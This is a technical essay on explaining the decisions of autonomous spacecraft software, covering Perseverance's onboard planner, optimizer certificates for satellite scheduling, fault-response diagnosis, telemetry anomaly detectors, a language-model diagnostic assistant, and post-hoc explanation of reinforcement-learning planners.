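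Software adds some of the constraints and activities in a plan, which can make an explanation confusing. Connell and colleagues report that in the early months of onboard planning, the ground tools added constraints to every plan to keep activities in order and limit how far they could shift. According to Chien, if an activity that needs heating has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the planning software protects it by adding a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, which wakes the rover sooner and uses extra energy. A scientist whose picture fails for lack of energy may not recognise the helper on the list, so it would be useful to show which constraints and activities came from software.

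Crosscheck also explains only one schedule at a time. Reich and Chien report that the onboard planner makes an average of about 16 schedules per sol, with a range of 5 to 55. To find out why an activity didn't happen on Mars, an engineer first has to find the planner run that dropped it, and can then replay that run on the ground. In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues planned to use Crosscheck on records of what the rover had done, and to have it suggest specific changes.

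Connell and colleagues often found it harder to agree on the new process and earn trust than to write the software. They left some of the planner's more complex constraints out of the ground tools and warn that extra capabilities can add to operators' mental load. A simpler set of constraints would presumably also make rejections easier to explain.

### Certificates from an optimizer

Some schedulers, called optimizers, score whole schedules and look for the best one that breaks no constraint, instead of placing activities in a queue. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) proposes a way to explain the decisions of an optimizer that assigns image requests to Earth observation satellites. Each explanation is a certificate, a short list of constraints and decisions from the optimizer's own model that other software can check.

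In Khan's model, each request has a value, which the optimizer multiplies by 1 + α(P − 1), where P is the request's priority and α sets how much priority counts. If α is 0.5, a request with priority 3 counts twice as much as one with the same value and priority 1. The optimizer subtracts penalties for expected cloud, slow delivery and the use of ground stations. It can schedule an image only if the satellite has enough memory to store it and a later contact in which to send it to Earth.

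When an operator asks why a request is missing, the software adds a rule that the schedule must include it and runs the solver again. If no schedule can include the request, the software looks for a minimal conflict by removing one constraint at a time and checking whether a schedule has become possible. It puts the constraint back if so, and otherwise leaves it out for good.

To see how deletion works, suppose the model for the 30-minute arm activity also has a memory limit. The activity still doesn't fit without that limit, so the software discards it. Without the scientists' window, the activity fits at 13:00, so the software puts the window back. The activity would fit at 10:00 without the rule about the earlier activity, or at 11:30 if the arm were always free, so the software keeps those constraints too. After four checks, the software has the same three constraints that Crosscheck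 would find.

Deletion guarantees that no constraint on the final list is superfluous. The list may not be the shortest possible, although Khan describes it that way. If the model has two separate conflicts, the order of deletion determines which one the operator sees, and repairing that one leaves the other in place. Crosscheck, by contrast, always reports the smallest conflicts first, but it takes longer if they are large.

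In the other case, a schedule that includes the request exists but scores lower. A contrastive explanation then lists what the request would displace and how much value the schedule would lose. Suppose a satellite has room for two images, and the optimizer chose B and C, worth 9 and 8 points. If an operator asks why A, worth 7, was left out, the explanation is that including A would displace C and lower the total from 17 to 16. If the operator still disagrees, the dispute is about the values people assigned to the images, and the solver can't resolve it.

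Khan adds a check meant to keep this list short. The software tests whether A could run together with each displaced image and, if so, removes that image from the list. Read literally, the check can remove too much. A and C would fit together if B were dropped, so the software would remove C and report to the operator that A displaces nothing. It would be safer to report that dropping C would be the smallest loss and that B could be dropped instead.

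To explain why a request is in the schedule, the software lists the constraints that have no slack left around it, such as memory that would be full right after the image. It also swaps in a rejected request and reports how much value the schedule would lose. The operator learns more from this than from the request's priority, since a low-priority image may have been scheduled only because it was small enough to fit.

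For "what would let it in?", the software looks for the cheapest correction. Operators first list the settings they could change, such as the cloud limit or the reserve of free memory, and give each change a cost. The software then solves

minimise Σ wᵢ(|Δᵢ|), such that a schedule including the request is possible

where Δᵢ is the change to setting i and wᵢ gives the cost of a change of that size. In one of Khan's examples, a request would fit if the operators accepted a 28 percent forecast of cloud instead of 20, or if they added a 12-minute contact with a ground station. Because this calculation may use a simplified model, the software solves the full scheduling problem again to confirm that the correction works.

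A larger change can carry a smaller penalty. In the arm example, the team could keep the arm free for 15 more minutes or extend the window by an hour. If the penalty is 3 points a minute for delaying the arm's next job and half a point a minute for extending the window, the arm change totals 45 points and the window change 30. The result depends on these penalties, which people have to estimate. People also have to decide which limits the software can't suggest changing. If it can suggest changing the minimum battery charge, it may well suggest lowering it.

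### The Svalbard test

Khan tested the certificates on three radar satellites, with ten requests for images over 12 hours. He allowed only one ground station, on Svalbard in the Arctic. Two satellites orbit at 53 degrees to the equator, so they never come within reach of the station and can't return any data. The third passes close to the poles and has four contacts with the station. Each satellite has 8 GB of memory, already 80 percent full, which leaves 1.6 GB, and each image needs 1.8 GB. The solver scheduled one request and left out nine, two because they would have displaced more important ones and seven because they were impossible.

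The seven certificates cited 15 constraints in all. Khan checked whether each constraint was in the model, whether the constraints in each certificate were enough to rule out the request, and whether each one was necessary. All 15 passed. He then corrected the model according to each certificate, for example by adding memory or a downlink contact, and all seven requests could be scheduled. The solver produced the same certificates with all eight random seeds.

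These results confirm that the program works as intended on this case. The sound and stable certificates were expected because, as Khan acknowledges, the deletion method guarantees them by design. The corrections came from simple rules, such as adding memory when a certificate cited memory, so the seven successes don't test the search for the minimal correction. The results also don't cover the contrastive explanations, since Khan took these measurements only on the seven impossible requests.

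Khan also wrote a post-hoc baseline that inspects the finished schedule without access to the solver. For each rejected request, it picks the imaging opportunity with the fewest apparent obstacles and reports those obstacles as the cause. For two of the seven rejections, it wrongly listed a missing downlink as a cause alongside a lack of memory, when the lack of memory alone ruled out the request. An operator who trusted that explanation might pay for a ground contact that would make no difference.

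In three other cases, the certificates identified a joint cause. The 53-degree satellites had no downlink and the polar satellite had too little memory, so no satellite could do the job. The baseline reported only the lack of a downlink in all three cases.

It isn't clear how much harm this would do. According to Khan, removing either obstacle would allow the request to be scheduled. If that is right, the baseline's answer would still lead to a working repair, and the operator would lose only the option of an easier one. But the 53-degree satellites also start with 1.6 GB free, so by the stated figures, a contact after the image would not be enough. The satellite would also have to send some data to Earth before taking the image. The case supports the point that a tool should consider all the satellites together, but its diagnosis of these three requests needs checking.

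The whole comparison uses one instance, which Khan constructed so that these problems would arise. Khan, who works for the company Serana AI, built the baseline himself and treated the certificates as the correct answers. No operators took part. A slightly better baseline could report the obstacle for every satellite, which would show readers both causes. Khan accepts that checking every candidate would reduce the wrong attributions, but argues that it still couldn't prove both causes necessary. His results are good evidence that a simple post-hoc tool can mislead people, but only weak evidence of how often existing tools do.

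The method is fast enough for small batches. Producing all seven certificates took 0.44 seconds on a desktop processor. In larger artificial cases, batches of 25 to 50 requests took less than 15 seconds and a batch of 200 took 14 minutes. Each certificate is independent, so several computers could share the work. Like a replay, a certificate can't reveal an error in the model.

### Explanations in the form of a dialogue

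A certificate may still be hard to read, as Crosscheck's users found with valid intervals. Cheyenne Powell and Annalisa Riccardi at the University of Strathclyde have worked on ways for operators to question a satellite schedule in more familiar terms. They argue that people need explanations to understand what is happening on board, even when nothing has gone wrong.

One method is argumentation, which sets out the reasons for and against a decision. *Explaining AI decisions in autonomous satellite scheduling via computational argumentation* (Powell and Riccardi, 2024) sorts conditions into those that support a decision, those that attack it and those that are neutral. Free memory might support taking a picture now, while thick cloud would attack it. The same condition can count either way, since two free gigabytes would support taking a small picture but not a large one. People weigh decisions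 in much the same way, so an operator can follow the reasoning without knowing how a solver works.

Another method stores the schedule as a knowledge graph, which Powell and Riccardi (2023), in *Question answering over knowledge graphs for explainable satellite scheduling*, describe as a network whose nodes represent real-world things. A picture might have links to the camera that takes it, the memory that holds it and the ground contact that returns it. If Tuesday's contact fails, an operator can follow the links to find every picture it was due to return. An article with the same title combines such graphs with large language models so that operators can ask questions in ordinary language and explore different scheduling scenarios.

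Powell and Riccardi (2025) use language models to write explanations of schedules in *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*. *Explainable AI in satellite scheduling* (2026), a doctoral thesis, combines language models, knowledge graphs and argumentation for use on board and on the ground.

These methods make it easier to ask follow-up questions, which a fixed failure note doesn't allow. Khan doesn't dispute that they improve the interaction, but he objects that they lack a formal guarantee that an explanation matches the optimizer's model. He designed his baseline to represent the approach they share, but he didn't run Powell and Riccardi's software, so the baseline's errors don't measure that software's errors. A knowledge graph with accurate entries can correctly answer which pictures used a contact. Whether it can also establish why the solver rejected a picture depends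 on what information it contains.

The two approaches can work together. *TRACE-cs* (2024) describes a system that explains university course schedules. It argues that logic should supply the content and a language model the wording, because language models write fluently but can't reliably reason consistently. Khan similarly allows a language model, an argument or a knowledge graph to rephrase or reorder a certificate, as long as it adds no claims.

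For the arm activity, the solver would supply the three constraints, their times and the 15 minutes they leave. A language model could then use this output to answer a geologist who asks, "Why didn't we get the close-up?" If she asks whether the close-up would fit with a later start for the arm's next job, the software should run the scheduler again and give the language model the new result, because a plausible guess would look just as convincing as a computed answer. A simple program could reject any answer containing a time or constraint that isn't in the solver's output. It would also have to check for omissions. For example, "The arm was busy" is true but omits that the geologist could get her close-up by extending her own window.

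## Explaining a fault response

Engineers can explain a planner's decision by searching again through the goals and constraints they gave it. A fault response is harder to explain because it depends on the condition of hardware that nobody can inspect. The software may have only seconds to act on a few measurements, so engineers have to check its diagnosis as well as its action.

Castano and colleagues expect fault-protection engineers to ask about the trigger, the diagnosis and the reaction. Engineers can answer these questions directly from onboard records. Planning the recovery also requires knowing which other causes fit the evidence and which commands are now safe, and the answers may involve causes that the software never checked for.

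### A camera observation interrupted during an engine burn

In JPL's Neptune scenario, an engine burn draws too much power for an unspecified reason, so the cause and figures here are invented.

During the burn, the spacecraft should draw 370 watts, of which the camera uses 45. The software measures the load once a second. If five readings in a row exceed 400 watts, it switches off the camera. Engineers call the required number of readings the persistence count.

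| Time after ignition | Event | Load reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The engine starts while the camera is taking pictures | 370 W |
| 2:10 | The load passes the limit and the count begins | 430 W |
| 2:14 | The fifth high reading triggers the rule | 430 W |
| 2:15 | The software switches off the camera | 385 W |
| 2:20 | The load is still below the limit, so the software records "camera overload" as its diagnosis | 385 W |
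| 9:00 | The burn ends on time, and the planner moves the observation to day 3 | Not needed |

The software took the right action. The camera was the only load the spacecraft could do without, and switching it off left enough power to finish the burn. But its diagnosis was wrong, because the extra 60 watts were going to a fuel-line heater that had stuck on.

The load readings are evidence against the diagnosis. Switching off the camera reduced the load by 45 watts, which is what a healthy camera uses. If the camera had been drawing the extra 60 watts, the load would have fallen by 105 watts, to 325 watts. An engineer can make this check only if the record includes the load before and after the action. Without those readings, a message that the software had switched off an overloaded camera and brought the load back to normal would look convincing.

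At least two causes fit the readings. The heater may have stuck on, or the load sensor may be reading 60 watts too high. A thermometer on the fuel line could distinguish between them, because a heater that was on would warm the line.

If the engineers accept the camera diagnosis, they will probably keep the camera off and lose the observation on day 3. They may also put the next burn at risk. Suppose that burn needs the 30-watt transmitter but not the camera. The engineers would expect a load of 355 watts, but the reading would be 415. With nothing left to switch off, the fault response might stop the engine.

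Operators can decide what to command before they find the root cause. A command is reasonably safe if its result would be acceptable under every cause that still fits the evidence. The camera can run on day 3 with the engine off, because neither remaining cause involves the camera. A burn with the transmitter on isn't safe under either cause, since the software would react to a reading of 415 watts even if the sensor was wrong. With the transmitter off, the reading would be 385 watts in both cases, so the burn could go ahead as long as the fuel line wasn't overheating.

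The six participants in Castano and colleagues' user study worked through a different scenario, a flyby during which the camera reset.

### Explaining threshold rules

The threshold rule and the five high readings fully explain why the software switched off the camera, but not why the load rose. In the example, the diagnosis came from a second rule, under which the software reported whatever it had just switched off as the cause.

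The persistence count prevents noise from triggering a response. If one reading in a hundred exceeds the limit by chance, a rule that acted on single readings would trigger about every 100 seconds. Five such readings in a row would occur about once in 300 years, assuming the noise in each reading is independent of the others. But the count also delays the response and hides brief faults. A heater that came on for four seconds every minute would never trigger the rule, because each normal reading resets the count to zero. To find out why the software didn't respond, an engineer would need to know the highest value the count reached.

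Rules are harder to understand when one rule's action changes the readings another depends on. Suppose a second rule restarts the camera whenever it has sent no data for 20 seconds, and a third switches to a backup camera after three failed restarts. The power rule switches off the camera. Twenty seconds later the restart rule switches it back on, the load returns to 430 watts, and the power rule switches it off again. This repeats until three restarts have failed and the third rule switches to the backup camera.

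The last event record would show a camera failure, although the camera was never faulty and every rule worked as written. A faithful explanation of the last action alone would therefore lead engineers to the wrong equipment. They need the whole chain of events, including how each action changed the readings that triggered the next one.

Different persistence counts can also put alarms in a misleading order. Suppose a voltage drops, and four seconds later a pump slows down as a result. The voltage rule waits ten seconds before raising an alarm and the pump rule waits three, so the pump alarm comes at seven seconds and the voltage alarm at ten. An engineer who reads the alarms in order might conclude that the pump caused the voltage drop. Recording when each reading first crossed its limit would prevent this mistake.

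Satellite designers arrange fault responses in levels so that small problems don't disturb the whole spacecraft. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes a scheme in which a device at the lowest level corrects its own fault and the satellite stays in the same mode. The software can detect some complex faults only at the level of the whole system, where it can't identify the failed unit. It then reconfigures the entire satellite, which can put it out of service for several hours or days. An accurate explanation of such a response has to state that the software couldn't identify the failed unit.

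Eu:CROPIS, a German satellite, also had several levels of fault response. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) describes a simplified version of the software that handled its magnetic torquers, which turn a satellite by acting against Earth's magnetic field. This software received reports of non-critical and severe errors. As a last resort, it could leave a problem to the operators, who then had to restore normal operations. They would need more information than the label "severe error", so the spacecraft should also keep the readings behind that label.

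### Diagnosing a fault from a model

An engineer could reject the camera diagnosis because a faulty camera would have made the load fall further. Model-based diagnosis automates this kind of comparison. Engineers write a model of how each component behaves when it works, and the software uses the model to predict the readings. If the model is right and a reading differs from the prediction, at least one component involved in that prediction must be faulty.

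Consider an invented coolant line with a valve, followed by a flow meter and a pressure sensor. After the software opens the valve, coolant should flow and the pressure should be high. The pressure is high, but the flow meter reads zero. This produces two conflicts:

- The valve and the flow meter can't both be working, because coolant would pass through the open valve and the meter would measure it.
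- The flow meter and the pressure sensor can't both be working, because in the model high pressure means that coolant is flowing.

Each is a minimal conflict, like those between scheduling constraints, but it consists of assumptions that components work. A possible diagnosis must remove both conflicts.

| Suspected fault | Removes the first conflict? | Removes the second? | Possible diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
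| Valve only | Yes | No | No |
| Pressure sensor only | No | Yes | No |
| Flow meter only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Valve and pressure sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software can rank the candidates by how often components fail. If each component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others, a faulty flow meter is about 1,000 times as likely as a valve and a pressure sensor both being faulty at the same time.

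An explanation based on this method can show which assumptions conflicted, which faults could account for the readings, and why one fault ranks first. Engineers can also use the model to choose a test. For example, closing the valve will make the pressure reading fall if only the flow meter is faulty, but the reading won't change if the valve has stuck closed and the pressure sensor has stuck high. Engineers call this active diagnosis, and the 2019 study adds it to a satellite's existing fault response as an onboard procedure. The test also stops the coolant, so engineers first have to check that the equipment can go without cooling while the valve is closed.

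The diagnosis can still be wrong if the model omits the real cause. Suppose something has blocked the line beyond the sensors. All three components are working, and both readings are correct because coolant can't flow and pressure builds up behind the blockage. If the chance of a blockage is 1 in 2,000, a flow meter fault is only twice as likely. The software would still rate the meter fault 1,000 times as likely as the only other candidate in its model. The test could also mislead, because closing the valve would trap the pressure and leave the reading high. The software would then diagnose two simultaneous faults. Such an unlikely diagnosis should make an engineer suspect the model.

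Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnosis program, also compared a model with observations. The model listed the states each component could be in, including failed ones, and Livingstone searched for the most likely combination that fitted the commands and readings. The team tested it in flight with simulated faults. In one test, Remote Agent correctly ignored false information from a sensor. In another, a thruster was stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a way of controlling the spacecraft that didn't need it. Other software converted the measurements into categories such as "high" and "low" before Livingstone used them, so an engineer checking a diagnosis would also want the original numbers.

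### What abnormal channels reveal about the cause

Some anomaly detectors learn what normal telemetry looks like and raise an alarm when new data differ from it, so engineers don't have to model every component or set a limit for every channel. These detectors have no list of faults, so they can't name a cause by themselves, but many can list the channels that looked abnormal.

Operations engineers at ESA consider such a list important. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes a test they helped design, which uses real telemetry from two missions with 844 annotated events. The engineers ranked what they want from a detector. Avoiding false alarms and finding real anomalies came first, followed by identifying the affected subsystems and then the affected channels. They would much rather a detector miss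 some channels than list many irrelevant ones. Raising a single alarm for each anomaly and timing it accurately ranked lower.

Kotowski and colleagues also list nine technical requirements. A detector must give a yes-or-no answer and be able to work on live data. The list of affected channels is among the recommendations. None of the nine requires the detector to identify a cause. Engineers investigate the cause themselves, checking the affected subsystems first and then the channels within them.

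The channels that a detector lists show where telemetry became abnormal, but the fault may be elsewhere. If a heater's cable comes loose, a nearby fuel tank will cool and other heaters may have to work harder. The detector might list the tank's temperature and the other heaters' currents, but not the disconnected heater if the ground doesn't monitor its current. The list can still narrow the search. If only one of two thermometers on the same tank gives abnormal readings, the fault is more likely to be in the thermometer than in the tank.

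Engineers may also need information that isn't in the telemetry channels. The benchmark treats a reset that operators commanded as a "rare nominal event" and an unexpected reset as an anomaly. The two may look alike in the telemetry, so an explanation has to include the command history. On the second mission, 613 of the 644 annotated events were rare nominal events, and none of the tested detectors could explicitly distinguish them from anomalies.

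Detectors also often misidentify which channels an event affects. Kotowski and colleagues found that false detections often spread to irrelevant channels because the channels are closely connected. On the full set of channels from the first mission, the most precise detector had an average channel precision of 0.51, so about half the channels it flagged for an event were irrelevant. It also raised many false alarms, with an event precision of only 0.007, where 1 is perfect. On the second mission, a simple method that flags values far from the normal average had a channel precision of 0.96 but found only 38 percent of the affected channels.

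These results don't show how often a channel list leads engineers to the right cause. ESA removed the channel names and measurement types from the public data to protect sensitive information, so outside researchers can't use the benchmark to find out.

### Labels from inside a detector

A detector might be more helpful if it also described the kind of anomaly it found. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with "peepholes", short summaries of a neural network's internal activity.

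The data came from an ESA Earth observation mission. The satellite has four reaction wheels, which turn it by spinning faster or slower. Each wheel has four telemetry channels covering properties such as motor performance, rotation and temperature. The network's input is a window of 16 successive samples from all 16 channels. The researchers trained it on about 850,000 of these windows, all of them normal.

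The network is an autoencoder, which encodes its input and then reconstructs it from the encoding. Because it was trained only on normal data, it reconstructs unusual data badly, and a reconstruction error above a threshold triggers an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that fewer than one normal window in 1,000 would trigger one.

When an alarm occurs, the software produces a peephole in three steps. It starts with the last layer of the encoder and uses a method from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, to find the 50 directions in the layer's input that most affect its output. This reduces the layer's activity to 50 numbers. Next, the software calculates how likely those numbers are to belong to each of 50 clusters that it found in earlier data. Finally, it converts the clusters into labels that people can read:

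p = Ud

Here d contains the probability of each cluster, and U contains the share of each label among the known examples in each cluster. The result, p, is called the peephole.

In an invented example, an alarm has an 80 percent chance of belonging to cluster A and a 20 percent chance of belonging to cluster B. Of the known examples in A, 90 percent were offsets (constant shifts in the readings) and 10 percent were steps (sudden jumps). In B, 30 percent were offsets and 70 percent were steps. The peephole therefore assigns a probability of 78 percent to an offset (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 22 percent to a step.

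The researchers created labelled examples by adding noise, an offset, a brief spike or a step to normal data, or by changing its frequency content. Each disturbance had as much energy as the normal signal, whereas a slowly wearing bearing might at first change the signal much less. In one test they corrupted all 16 channels, and in another only the four channels of one wheel.

The autoencoder distinguished corrupted data from normal data almost perfectly. When all the channels were corrupted, the peepholes generally identified the type of disturbance, though they partly confused changes in frequency content with noise and steps. They were less reliable when only one wheel's data was corrupted, tending to confuse changes in frequency content with noise, and offsets with steps.

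Identifying the affected wheel was harder. The peepholes could do it for noise and spikes, but for the other disturbances they strongly favoured the first wheel. Capelli and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the autoencoder, though their results don't rule out a contribution from the clustering. Whatever the cause, the error is useful for developers to know about, but in operations it could be dangerous. If a satellite needs three of its four wheels and the third develops an offset, an operator who relied on a label identifying the first wheel might switch off a healthy wheel and keep using the faulty one.

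The researchers also tried the method on one real anomaly that experts had identified. The peepholes suggested an offset or a step, and the telemetry showed a matching trend. This is encouraging, but an engineer might have recognised the same shape on a graph. The label also doesn't show whether the cause was a worn bearing, a motor fault or a badly calibrated sensor. An unfamiliar kind of anomaly would also be a problem because the probabilities always add up to 100 percent, so the software would have to describe it with familiar labels.

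Peepholes use the network's internal activity, so they are more closely connected to the detector than a description based only on telemetry. But the labels only show which known disturbances produced similar activity in one layer. The alarm depends on the reconstruction error, which also involves the decoder, so that activity may not be what caused the alarm. Capelli and colleagues report no tests with operators, so it is unknown whether peepholes would help them choose the right command.

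### A language model as a diagnostic assistant

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SpaceHMchat, an assistant that helps people who monitor spacecraft power systems determine what the system is doing, detect anomalies, identify faults and choose repairs. The researchers present it as an assistant rather than a fully automatic system because they want people to stay in control.

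For the first of these tasks, engineers give the language model a decision tree. In one step, the spacecraft counts as being in sunlight if the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt. The model works through the tree and writes out each step, and in 50 trials it got all 350 steps right. Anyone can check its answers against the tree and the readings, much as they could with a threshold rule. Without the tree, an unmodified language model reported that attitude control and communications were also healthy, although the data came from a power system.

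Identifying faults is harder. Di and colleagues trained a language model on data from a test rig that reproduces a spacecraft power system and can simulate 17 types of fault. On more than 85,000 samples, the model identified the fault correctly 89.43 percent of the time. It also gives a reason for each answer. The study measured accuracy, speed and the logic of the decision-tree steps, among other things, but not whether the model used its stated reason to reach its answer. A model could learn to name the right fault and write a plausible reason that played no part in its answer.

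To help choose repairs, SpaceHMchat searches technical documents for possible root causes and similar cases. When a load had lost its connection, for example, it suggested a worn connector or radiation damage. These suggestions could help engineers think of other causes, though a cause from old reports may not fit the current telemetry. Of the 965 references it gave in the tests, 939 led to a document. According to Di and colleagues, the other 26 had lost their source details, but their content was in the knowledge base.

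In one published example, SpaceHMchat diagnoses an open circuit in battery pack 2 while the spacecraft is in shadow. Its explanation is that the pack's current is zero, while packs 3 and 4 are supplying 0.34 and 0.35 amps. This is clear and easy to check, but a failed current sensor on a healthy pack would also read zero.

Other figures in the explanation are a reason to check the sensor. SpaceHMchat cites a voltage of 16.4 volts and a power of 16.8 watts as evidence that the batteries are supplying the energy. Dividing the power by the voltage gives a current of 1.02 amps, but packs 3 and 4 together supply only 0.69 amps. If all the figures describe the same part of the circuit, 0.33 amps are unaccounted for, which is about what pack 2 would supply if it were working.

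The diagnosis may still be right. Di and colleagues present it as a success, and the power measurement may come from another part of the circuit. But the explanation doesn't mention the discrepancy or the possibility of a failed sensor. An engineer could check whether packs 3 and 4 are draining faster than usual, as they would if they were carrying pack 2's share of the load. Until she knows, she can plan for two working packs, which would be safe whether the pack or its sensor has failed.

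## What post-hoc explanation can and cannot show about a learned planner

Engineers can replay a learned planner's decision exactly, but this only reproduces the choice, and they can't read a reason for it from the numbers inside the network. Most explanations are therefore post-hoc. Engineers build them by varying the inputs, fitting a simpler model, or asking a language model for reasons.

### How a planner learns to schedule

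In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. It learns a policy, which assigns an action to each state of the spacecraft and its surroundings.

In *Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Earth-Observing Satellite Constellation Operations*, Herrmann, Stephenson and Schaub trained a policy for satellites that photograph targets on Earth. Every six minutes, the policy chooses whether to charge the battery, send data to the ground, photograph one of the next few targets, or fire thrusters so that the reaction wheels can slow down. Its inputs include the satellite's position, the positions and priorities of upcoming targets, the wheel speeds, the battery charge and the amount of stored data.

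The reward is based on what the researchers want the satellite to achieve in a 45-step simulation. The first time the satellite sends down an image of a target, it earns 1/(45p), where p is the target's priority, from 1 (highest) to 3. Taking the picture earns a tenth as much. If the battery runs out, the memory overflows or a wheel exceeds its maximum speed, the reward is −1, which cancels the reward for sending down 45 top-priority images.

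During training, a search program simulates many sequences of actions and estimates the value of taking each action in each state it visits:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here, s is the state, a is the action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A neural network then learns to reproduce these estimates. The satellite carries only the network, which scores every action, and the software picks the highest-scoring one. The search that explored the consequences took place on the ground, so the satellite has no record of it to send.

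Stephenson, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained a later policy directly by trial and error in *Learning Policies for Autonomous Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling over Semi-Markov Decision Processes*. A day of training on 32 processor cores covered 11 to 14 years of simulated flight. The policy network has two layers of 2,048 units, with about 4.2 million weighted connections between those layers alone.

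Engineers have good reasons to want such a planner. *A comparative analysis of reinforcement learning algorithms for earth-observing satellite scheduling* (Herrmann and Schaub, 2023) reports that the best policies earned at least 90 percent as much as a conventional optimizer when requests were evenly spread and not too dense, and that each decision took about 10 milliseconds. Herrmann and Schaub also see promise in being able to model the spacecraft in any form. A conventional optimizer often needs simplified equations, such as those for power, while a policy can learn from a detailed simulator.

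### Why there is no violated constraint to report

Perseverance's scheduler rejects a picture after calculating that no suitable time is left, but a learned policy makes no such calculation. In the study by Stephenson and colleagues, the policy could choose a request even if the satellite couldn't turn towards it in time, so it had to learn from experience which turns were possible. When requests clustered tightly around cities, the satellite missed up to 10 percent of those it attempted. The policy also had to learn when to charge. Charging earned no reward, but an empty battery ended the simulation and could bring a penalty.

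The policy combines all of these considerations into one score for each action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores charging at 0.22 and photographing a volcano at 0.20, so the satellite charges. The photograph might score 0.20 because it leads to rewards of only 0.20 and carries no risk. Or it might lead to rewards of 0.30 but carry a 10 percent chance of a failure worth −1, which also gives 0.20. An engineer who sees only the scores can't tell whether the photograph was unimportant or dangerous.

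The satellite can give an exact reason when conventional software overrules the network. Herrmann and colleagues put a safety shield around their policy. It checks whether the satellite is tumbling, the wheels are too fast, the battery is low or the memory is nearly full, and a table gives the response to each of the 16 combinations. The table reduces to four rules, which apply in this order:

1. If the wheels are too fast and the satellite isn't tumbling, slow the wheels.
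2. Otherwise, if the battery is low, charge it.
3. Otherwise, if the wheels are too fast, slow them.
4. Otherwise, if the memory is nearly full, send data to the ground.

If none of the rules applies, the network's choice goes ahead.

A decision record should therefore include both the network's choice and the shield's. Stephenson and colleagues found that their shield forced most of the charging in the tests with evenly spread requests. An explanation tool given only the final actions would use the network's internals to explain decisions that the shield made.

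### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each input a score for its contribution to an output. The software either changes the inputs and measures how the output changes, or calculates how sensitive the output is to small changes in them. For an image, it can display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the parts that seem to matter most.

A common method uses Shapley values. It starts from a reference state, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Suppose a planner charges its battery instead of photographing the volcano when the battery is at 62 percent and the satellite will enter Earth's shadow in 12 minutes. In the reference state, the battery is full and the shadow is far off. The table compares two invented planners. Planner A charges only if the battery is low and the shadow is near,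 while Planner B charges if either is true.

| State | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Battery low, shadow near (actual) | Charges | Charges |
| Battery full, shadow near | Takes the picture | Charges |
| Battery low, shadow far | Takes the picture | Charges |
| Battery full, shadow far (reference) | Takes the picture | Takes the picture |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ |

Planner A's decision changes when the method switches the second input, and planner B's changes when it switches the first, regardless of which input that is. Averaged over both orders, each input gets half the credit for either planner's decision. An operator who reads that the battery was 50 percent responsible might fully charge it before the next pass. Planner A would then take the picture, but planner B's decision would stay the same.

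Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general form of this limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their results cover methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. In a linear method, the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Shapley values and another popular method, integrated gradients, have both properties. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, the scores from such a method can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a changed input. Not every attribution is wrong, but the scores alone can't establish what the planner would have done, so the engineer has to run it on the changed input.

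Experiments on game-playing networks support the same conclusion. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey and colleagues treated explanations based on saliency maps as hypotheses and tested them by changing the game. In the Atari game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. When the researchers altered the score in different ways, the network played worse by different amounts, but the maps stayed similar. In Breakout, a map highlighted a tunnel through a wall of bricks, which suggested that the network had learned to aim for tunnels. Moving the tunnel showed that the highlighting depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

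A satellite planner's inputs make attribution harder still, because several of them carry the same information. Stephenson and colleagues trained one policy on the positions of the requests relative to the Earth, and another on their positions relative to the satellite, along with the pointing angles and the times when each request would be in view. All of these inputs can be calculated from each other, but the policy given Earth-relative positions performed about 20 percent worse. If one method attributes a decision to the angle and another attributes it to the position, both may be picking up the same influence.

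### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the planner. Engineers run the planner on thousands of states, record its choices, and fit a decision tree that predicts them. One branch might read, "If the battery is below 65 percent and the shadow is less than 15 minutes away, charge." Such a branch is easy to follow, but it is a faithful explanation only if the planner's choice depended on the same conditions.

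The usual measure of how well the tree imitates the planner is fidelity, the share of decisions on which the two agree. In a hypothetical test, engineers compare them on 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are off-nominal, for example because a wheel is failing or a sensor is stuck.

| Decisions | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 9,900 | 9,760 | 98.6% |
| Off-nominal | 100 | 40 | 40% |
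| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

Engineers mostly ask for explanations when something has gone wrong, and in those cases the tree predicts a different action from the planner's more often than not, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise 98 percent fidelity. A tree that got every off-nominal decision wrong could still reach 99 percent overall. The off-nominal result is also less precise because it is based on only 100 decisions. If they are a random sample, the true fidelity for off-nominal decisions could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 50 percent.

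The tree does badly here because it learned mainly from ordinary days. Engineers can improve it by simulating more faults, and they can report its fidelity separately for each kind of fault, but it could still fail on a fault that nobody simulated. They can also compare the tree's output with the planner's for the decision in question, and withhold the explanation if the two differ.

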